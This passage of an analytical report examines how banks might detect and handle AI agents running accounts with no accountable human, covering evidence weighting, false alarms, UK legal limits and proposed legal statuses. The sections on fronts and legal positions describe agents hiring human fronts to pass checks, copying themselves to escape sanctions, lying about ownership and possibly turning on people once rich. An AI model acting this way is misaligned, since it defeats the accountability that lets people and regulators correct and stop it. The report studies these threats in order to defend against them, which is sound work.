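The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, measured how much better institutions detect money laundering when they share information. It simulated 1.8 million bank accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each detection model flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of accounts. Banks working alone found 44 per cent of the illicit accounts, and the payment system that connects them found 39 per cent. When the payment system shared its warnings with the banks, they found 12 per cent more, which would bring them to about 49 per cent. For types of scheme new to the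 models, the improvement was 26 per cent.

The banks and the payment system together still missed about half of the illicit accounts. Accounts without a principal would probably be harder to find. In the simulation, 1 in 100 accounts was illicit, whereas only 1 in 60,000 of the example bank's automated accounts has no principal, a share 600 times smaller. The models also worked far better when they could learn from confirmed past cases, and there are hardly any confirmed cases of agents with no owner. The experiment left out business accounts and cryptocurrency, which such an agent would probably use. But it combined only two views of the same payments, and a cloud provider's records might add quite different information.

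Sharing customers' records more widely would raise serious privacy problems. The BIS Innovation Hub avoided some of them by using no names or addresses and by having the payment system send banks only warnings about suspicious accounts. It did not examine the legal questions.

A bank can often avoid the problem by asking the customer for the missing evidence. The poster shop's owner can log in to her hosting account, show the latest bill, and sign a message with the key to her agent's wallet, all in about ten minutes. An agent with no owner may have the same logins and keys, so the bank should combine this request with an identity check, as with the pause test. If the shop's owner can't produce any of this evidence, the bank still has her name but little reason to think she controls the agent.

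## Weighing the evidence together and deciding what to do

No check on an account's owner, authority or continuing control is conclusive, so a bank has to combine several weak signs before deciding whether to act. A simple way to do this is to start with the odds that the account has no principal and multiply them by the likelihood ratio for each sign the bank finds. But this works only if the signs do not share a cause, and they often will.

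### Four signs in one account

The bank in the earlier examples has 6,000,000 automated accounts, 100 of them with no principal, so the odds that any one of them has no principal start at about 1 to 60,000. Suppose one account shows four signs: the bank can't verify its owner, no human has been in touch for a year, the agent has no delegation record, and nobody answers a month of challenges.

The assumed likelihood ratios are 30, 8, 5 and 50. The 30 lies between the earlier figures for an owner nobody could check and for a check that failed. The 8 assumes that a tenth of owners are passive, the 5 assumes that 80 per cent of honest owners have records for their agents, and the 50 is close to the earlier estimate for a month of calls and letters. Multiplying them gives:

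odds = (1/60,000) × 30 × 8 × 5 × 50 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50 per cent chance that the account has no principal. The unanswered challenge alone would have raised the chance to only about 1 in 1,200. The table shows how many accounts remain after each check, using assumed shares that produce these ratios.

| Sign | Share without a principal that show it | Share with one that show it | Left without a principal | Left with one | Chance of no principal |
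|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 100 | 5,999,900 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Owner the bank can't verify | 60% | 2% | 60 | 120,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A year without human contact | 80% | 10% | 48 | 12,000 | 1 in 250 |
| No delegation record | 100% | 20% | 48 | 2,400 | 1 in 50 |
| Unanswered challenge | 90% | 1.8% | 43 | 43 | 1 in 2 |

The order of the checks doesn't affect the result, but it greatly affects the amount of work. A bank can look for the first three signs in its own files at almost no cost. If a challenge takes an hour of staff time, one analyst would need about 16 months to challenge the remaining 2,448 accounts, but more than 3,000 years to challenge all 6,000,000. However, the first three checks also rule out 52 of the 100 accounts the bank is looking for, so it never challenges them.

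### Why the real chance is probably lower

A retired man might have set up an agent six years ago to manage the rent from a flat he lets out, and since then moved house, changed his phone number and let his passport expire. The bank can't verify him, he never gets in touch, he hasn't heard of delegation records, and the bank's messages go to his old address. His account shows all four signs, and his inattention to it explains them all.

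Owners like him are rare in the bank as a whole but common among the owners of accounts that already show three signs. If 18 per cent of the honest owners in that group fail to answer, rather than 1.8 per cent, the ratio for the challenge is 0.90/0.18, or 5, and the product of the four ratios falls from 60,000 to 6,000. About 475 accounts then fail the challenge, 43 of them without a principal, so the chance that an account in this group that fails has no principal is about 9 per cent.

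The bank therefore has to measure each ratio among accounts that already show the earlier signs. The other three probably overlap as well. If the ratios for silence and for a missing record were also half as large as assumed, the chance would be little more than 2 per cent.

Overlap between the signs among accounts without a principal raises the chance instead. An agent that nobody owns may fail every check, while one with a hired front may pass nearly all of them. If all 60 accounts with unverifiable owners also showed the other three signs, the chance would rise from 9 to about 12 per cent.

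### Measuring overlap without confirmed cases

Banks that look for money laundering have few confirmed cases to learn from, and *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds that methods are hard to compare because bank data is confidential. A bank looking for accounts without a principal may have no confirmed cases. But the most harmful overlap is among honest customers, and the bank has millions of them to learn from.

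It could measure that overlap like this:

1. Challenge a random 2,000 of all automated accounts.
2. Challenge a random 400 of the accounts that already show the other three signs.
3. Compare the shares that fail.
4. Keep tracing the owners who failed, to find out why.

With the numbers above, about 36 of the 2,000 would fail (1.8 per cent), as would about 78 of the 400 (19 per cent). The gap directly measures the overlap. About eight of the 400 would have no principal, too few to change the result much.

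Learning how accounts without a principal behave is harder. One source of evidence is the accounts of customers who have died. A bank often learns of a death weeks or months late, and in the meantime an agent on the account may have had nobody in charge of it. The bank could count how often each sign appeared during those periods. This would show how abandoned agents behave, though an agent that hides on purpose could behave quite differently.

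### What banks' experience with false alarms suggests

Banks are used to monitoring that does worse than a search in which one alert in eleven is right. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes ordinary monitoring as producing many alerts that rarely lead to a case or a report, although analysts still have to review and document each one.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of machine-learning tools, cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51 per cent while detecting 80 per cent of suspicious cases. A bank looking for accounts with no accountable human behind them could not simply copy this approach without past cases of such accounts.

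False alarms can also build up in reports to the authorities. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, examined EU countries between 2006 and 2016. On average, for every 100,000 people, a country received about 231 suspicious transaction reports a year and convicted about one person of money laundering. The other 230 reports were not necessarily wrong, because an investigation can use many reports and may end in a conviction for another crime.

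Jensen and colleagues also found that more reports were followed by more convictions, but the link became much weaker and statistically insignificant once they allowed for trends common to all the countries. One explanation is "crying wolf". A bank that risks a large fine for each case it fails to report protects itself by reporting almost everything, which makes the useful reports hard to pick out. Bank staff told Jensen and colleagues that they call these "defensive reports". The evidence from Italy is mixed. One study found that bankers probably cry wolf, while another suggests that some banks report too few high-risk cases.

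Bankers say the reports are useful. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by the American Bankers Association, in more than 83 per cent of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority recommended for prosecution, the main subject had a related report from a bank or similar business. So investigators often have a report to work with, but the figure doesn't measure how many reports concern people who did nothing wrong.

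If a regulator fined banks heavily for each account without a principal that they missed, it would probably get the same flood of reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the threat of fines also pushes banks to close accounts after reporting them, whether or not the customer broke the law.

### Asking, limiting, holding and closing

A bank doesn't need to be sure before it acts, but the harm its response could do to an honest owner should determine how sure it must be. Let *B* be the harm prevented by acting against an account without a principal, and *C* the loss to an honest owner if the bank is wrong. Acting does more good than harm when the chance that the account has no principal is greater than:

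*C* / (*C* + *B*)

In this table *B* is $50,000. All the amounts are assumptions, and for simplicity each response prevents the whole of the harm.

| Response | What the bank does | Loss to an honest owner | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Sends a challenge and asks about recent payments | $5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit | Allows the usual suppliers but blocks new payees | $100 | 1 in 500 |
| Hold | Stops outgoing payments but keeps the money safe | $5,000 | 9% |
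| Close | Ends the relationship | $20,000 | 29% |

An account with the first three signs has a 2 per cent chance of having no accountable human behind it, which is enough to justify asking questions and limiting the account. If a challenge goes unanswered, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. A hold becomes reasonable at roughly that level, but closing the account would still be premature.

These thresholds depend heavily on the guess about harm. If *B* were $500 million, because the agent might do something catastrophic, the formula would justify holding every automated account in the bank. Nobody knows the right value for *B*, so reducing *C* makes more sense. A hold that still lets wages, rent and tax go out does much less damage to an honest business, and the bank can reverse it within minutes.

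A hold also gives the bank more evidence, because it prompts honest owners to get in touch. Suppose the bank holds all 475 accounts that failed the challenge, and 90 per cent of the honest owners come forward within a few weeks. That leaves the 43 accounts that have no principal and about 43 whose honest owners haven't responded, perhaps because they are in hospital or in prison. The chance that a remaining account has no principal is back to 50 per cent, and an investigator can look into the 86 accounts one at a time.

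### Notice, freezing and reporting

UK law limits how quickly a bank can close an account. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a bank that ends an open-ended contract made since 28 April 2026 must normally give 90 days' notice, explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain. For older contracts the period is two months. Several exceptions could apply to accounts without a principal:

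- If the bank must carry out customer due diligence and can't, it need not give notice. This seems to fit an owner whom the bank is unable to verify.
- If it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is using the account in connection with serious crime, it need not give notice either.
- If the customer gave false information when opening the account, and the bank would have refused the true version, the bank must give notice promptly but need not wait 90 days. This could cover a front who claimed to be acting for herself.

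None of these clearly covers a verified owner who has only stopped responding, so the bank would probably have to give her the full 90 days. A hold or a limit matters more in her case, because an agent could move all its money elsewhere in that time.

Freezing money for longer usually requires the authorities. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making a payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for a further 31 days. The police can also ask a court to freeze an account for up to two years. These measures all require a suspicion of crime, and running an agent with nobody in charge is not obviously a crime.

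Jensen and colleagues note that almost all countries require banks to report suspicious transactions. American banks generally have 30 days after detecting the activity to report it, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect, which would often be the case here. In both countries the law restricts what a bank may tell the customer about a report. A bank should therefore ask its questions early, during routine due diligence, because an honest answer may remove any reason to report. If it does report, it should say that it could find no accountable person, not that it has found a rogue AI.

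### The people likeliest to suffer by mistake

Account closures are already common. *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gathered data from 34 firms for the year to June 2023. The middle half of the firms closed between 0.2 and 3.4 per cent of personal accounts and between 1 and 6.9 per cent of business accounts. The most common reasons by far were dormancy and concerns about financial crime, and the FCA found the same in its follow-up. The figures are only a rough guide because the firms compiled them in a hurry.

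By that standard, a careful search for missing principals would close very few accounts. Closing even 0.2 per cent of the example bank's 6,000,000 automated accounts would mean closing 12,000, whereas only 86 remain after the hold. But some of those 86 would belong to people with very little ability to defend themselves.

Broad risk categories have caught such people before. In 2018 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering. Charities and money transfer firms that send funds to high-risk countries have also reported closures and delays, according to the GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021). PYMNTS reports that the FCA has asked banks not to turn people away because they lack standard identification.

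Someone without a passport or a fixed address could fail several checks for the same reason. Her identity is hard to verify, letters don't reach her, and an issuer of delegation records may have turned her down. A bank that multiplied the likelihood ratios from these checks as if the checks were independent would be most wrong about people like her.

UK customers who disagree with a closure can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to keep the account open or reopen it. The FCA notes that France gives residents a right to an account and a quick appeal against closure, and that Belgium extends the right to businesses. The UK's nine largest banks and building societies must offer a basic account to eligible people who can't get another, but there is no equivalent for businesses. The poster shop could therefore lose its account and have no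 right to a replacement.

The bank needs to accept different evidence on appeal from what the failed check required, since a second call won't help a customer who has no phone. At some point a person has to appear, because an AI agent can write a convincing complaint. The bank should also record every successful appeal, since each one confirms an honest account and the bank can use it to correct its ratios.

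### When an agent hires a front

Once banks use these signs, an agent with nobody behind it has good reason to recruit a real person as the owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) warn of a market in which poor people sell their identity credentials to AIs. They suggest making credentials non-transferable, but this wouldn't stop someone from keeping her credential and using it on an agent's instructions.

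Suppose half of the 100 agents find fronts who pass every check. The number of agents' accounts with all four signs falls from 43 to about 22, while the number of honest accounts with all four stays at 432. The chance that an account with all four signs has no principal drops from 9 to about 5 per cent.

A front is expensive for the agent, however. Let *w* be her monthly wage, *L* the balance in the account, and *q* the chance each month that she takes the money or goes to the police. The agent's expected monthly cost is:

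*w* + *qL*

With a wage of $500, a balance of $10,000 and a 2 per cent chance of betrayal, the front costs $700 a month. The chart-selling agent in the earlier example spent $600 a month on new agents, so hiring her would cost more than its entire budget for making copies. An agent that could otherwise copy itself in an afternoon also has to recruit another person for each new account, or give one person many accounts, which a bank would notice more easily.

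Hiring a front exposes the agent in other ways. The front has messages from whoever recruited her, and her wages leave a record. If she answered an advertisement, others who answered it may lead investigators to more of the agent's accounts. She also has to be available whenever the bank calls, and to explain payments she didn't make. The agent can coach her, but then she learns more about what it does.

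A front who learns enough may become accountable, unlike the student who forwards a stranger's money. Suppose an agent keeps all its money in one woman's name, and she knows what it buys and can cut off its funds. She can stop the activity. Even if she is a reluctant or dishonest principal, an investigator can question her and a court can hold her responsible for her part.

A bank can require the named owner to hold a working pause control, explain a few payments each quarter, and confirm that she is not acting for anyone else. An agent that wants to keep the account must then give her real power over it or risk her failing the next check. These checks won't work if she has been told that she works for an ordinary company and the agent keeps most of its money elsewhere.

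### What to do with a confirmed case

Suppose a bank has established that nobody is behind the masterless poster seller, which has $40,000 in its account. The law does not settle what should happen next, and the table compares four positions.

| Position | What happens to the agent and its $40,000 | Who answers for later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | The bank holds the money, and the agent stops when it can't pay for servers | Nobody |
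| Require a human-owned corporation | It can continue if a human registers as its owner | The corporation, and in some cases its owner |
| Give it a default legal status | A court can treat it as a defendant and seize the money | The agent, out of whatever it holds |
| Register it without an owner | It can earn certain fees in its own name | Nobody beyond the agent |

### Excluding the agent and holding its money

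Arbel and colleagues compare a copied model with no resources, and so no computing power, to DNA in a test tube. Exclusion directly targets this dependence on resources, and no one has to identify the model in charge or its goals. It is also the only one of the four responses a bank can start on its own today.

The main objection to exclusion is that it may push agents out of sight. An honest agent that sells posters and loses its bank account has good reason to move to a wallet, where no bank can hold its money or ask it questions. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent has less to gain from going rogue if it can build up assets lawfully. Exclusion could also interrupt a useful service, such as the AI Leibo and colleagues imagine, which settles disputes so reliably that people keep using it after its owner has died.

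A hold protects the $40,000, but somebody still has to decide who gets it. Some of it may belong to customers waiting for posters, or to a printer who hasn't been paid.

### Requiring a human-owned "algorithmic corporation"

Arbel and colleagues propose a company run by AI and owned by humans, which could hold property, sign contracts and be taken to court. The company would receive a digital certificate, which an AI manager could use to give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent would check its permission against a public registry.

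Any action taken with a valid permission would legally be the company's. The company could not escape a debt by blaming one of its agents, so whoever ran it would have a strong incentive to guard its permissions. In ordinary dealings, a shop would see only the company's number, but investigators could find out who owned the company.

Arbel and colleagues think registration would eventually have to be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, a dishonest agent can lie about its identity, and some businesses would prefer not to know who their customers are. Agents would therefore have to register and businesses to check registration, with penalties that could include sharing liability for the harm. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar rule, in which a registry ties every AI system to an identified legal person and organisations admit only registered agents.

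This approach is attractive because useful agents can keep working while a human remains legally accountable for them. Blycha and colleagues give a recent example. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The state could not have brought such a case against an agent with nobody behind it.

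An agent without an owner would have to find one, and the cheapest option would be someone who owns the company in name only. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner who put in $100 would usually risk only that, although courts could hold her liable for more if the company had too little capital or was a cover for fraud. But Arbel and colleagues also note that a human owner could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up, so an owner who knows she can do this has real power over it.

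They also discuss the worry that an AI might behave well until it is rich enough to turn on people. They reply that courts could at least seize its wealth, and that other AI-run companies would have reasons to defend a legal order they profit from. The first reply is convincing only for assets the AI keeps in the system, and the second assumes that the other companies' AIs would not prefer to join it.

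### Giving the agent a default legal status

Leibo and colleagues agree that the law should look for an owner first, but they think a rule requiring one will fail in the cases that matter most, when the owner has died, is hidden or escapes liability. They would therefore let courts sanction the agent itself.

Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on maritime law. Ships can do great damage while their owners are far away, so courts can arrest the ship itself and, if no owner comes to defend it, sell it to pay the claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues see legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can split up, so an AI agent could be a defendant without gaining a vote. A court might seize the agent's money or withdraw its registration, and the law might require it to keep a fund to cover damage.

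This gives the poster seller's customers somebody to sue, which no search for a missing owner can do. However, an agent, unlike a ship, can copy itself. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and return with new credentials, much as a dishonest trader dissolves one company and opens another. They suggest recording which agent created which and putting the descendants of sanctioned agents on probation, but that would work only for copies that register.

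People might also use the status to avoid responsibility. Arresting a ship often brings its owner to court because the owner wants it back, but a developer who has already taken the profits might abandon an agent and let it be the defendant. A default status would therefore need a rule that it never replaces the liability of any human who can be found.

### Registering the agent in its own right

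Morrison goes furthest, with a draft technical scheme in which an agent with no owner registers itself. The agent submits a signed statement naming only itself and pays the registry. It then gets a receipt and can earn a share of the fees from lookups of its identity record. The field for the principal's name is left blank to mark the agent as ownerless.

The argument for the scheme is that it would let an honest agent without an owner declare what it is. Other draft standards for agents' identity provide no way to do this, because they either require a human or organisation behind the agent or leave the question open. If such agents registered, a bank would know at once that there was nobody to contact and could set limits without months of checks.

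The draft includes some safeguards against fraud: an agent should not earn from looking up its own record, the registry should cap the agent's earnings, and the operator can end its right to earn without altering the original entry. But the payment shows only that the agent has money, and an agent that leaves the field blank may still have a principal. A developer who wanted to avoid liability could have an agent register as ownerless. If the agent then did harm, the entry would not lead to anyone who could explain its actions or stop it.

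An agent with bad intentions would not register. The scheme could still help a bank separate agents that declare they have no owner from those that falsely claim one, and the bank could reasonably treat a false claim as the more serious sign. Morrison's draft and its sample software are both unfinished, and the software is off by default.

Algorithmic corporations and a default legal status would both need new laws. Until then, the bank's best course with the poster seller is probably to hold the $40,000, keep looking for a person, and ask a court how to pay the customers and the printer. If the law later allows it, someone could apply to take over the business as its registered owner, and would then have to respond to people who contact it.
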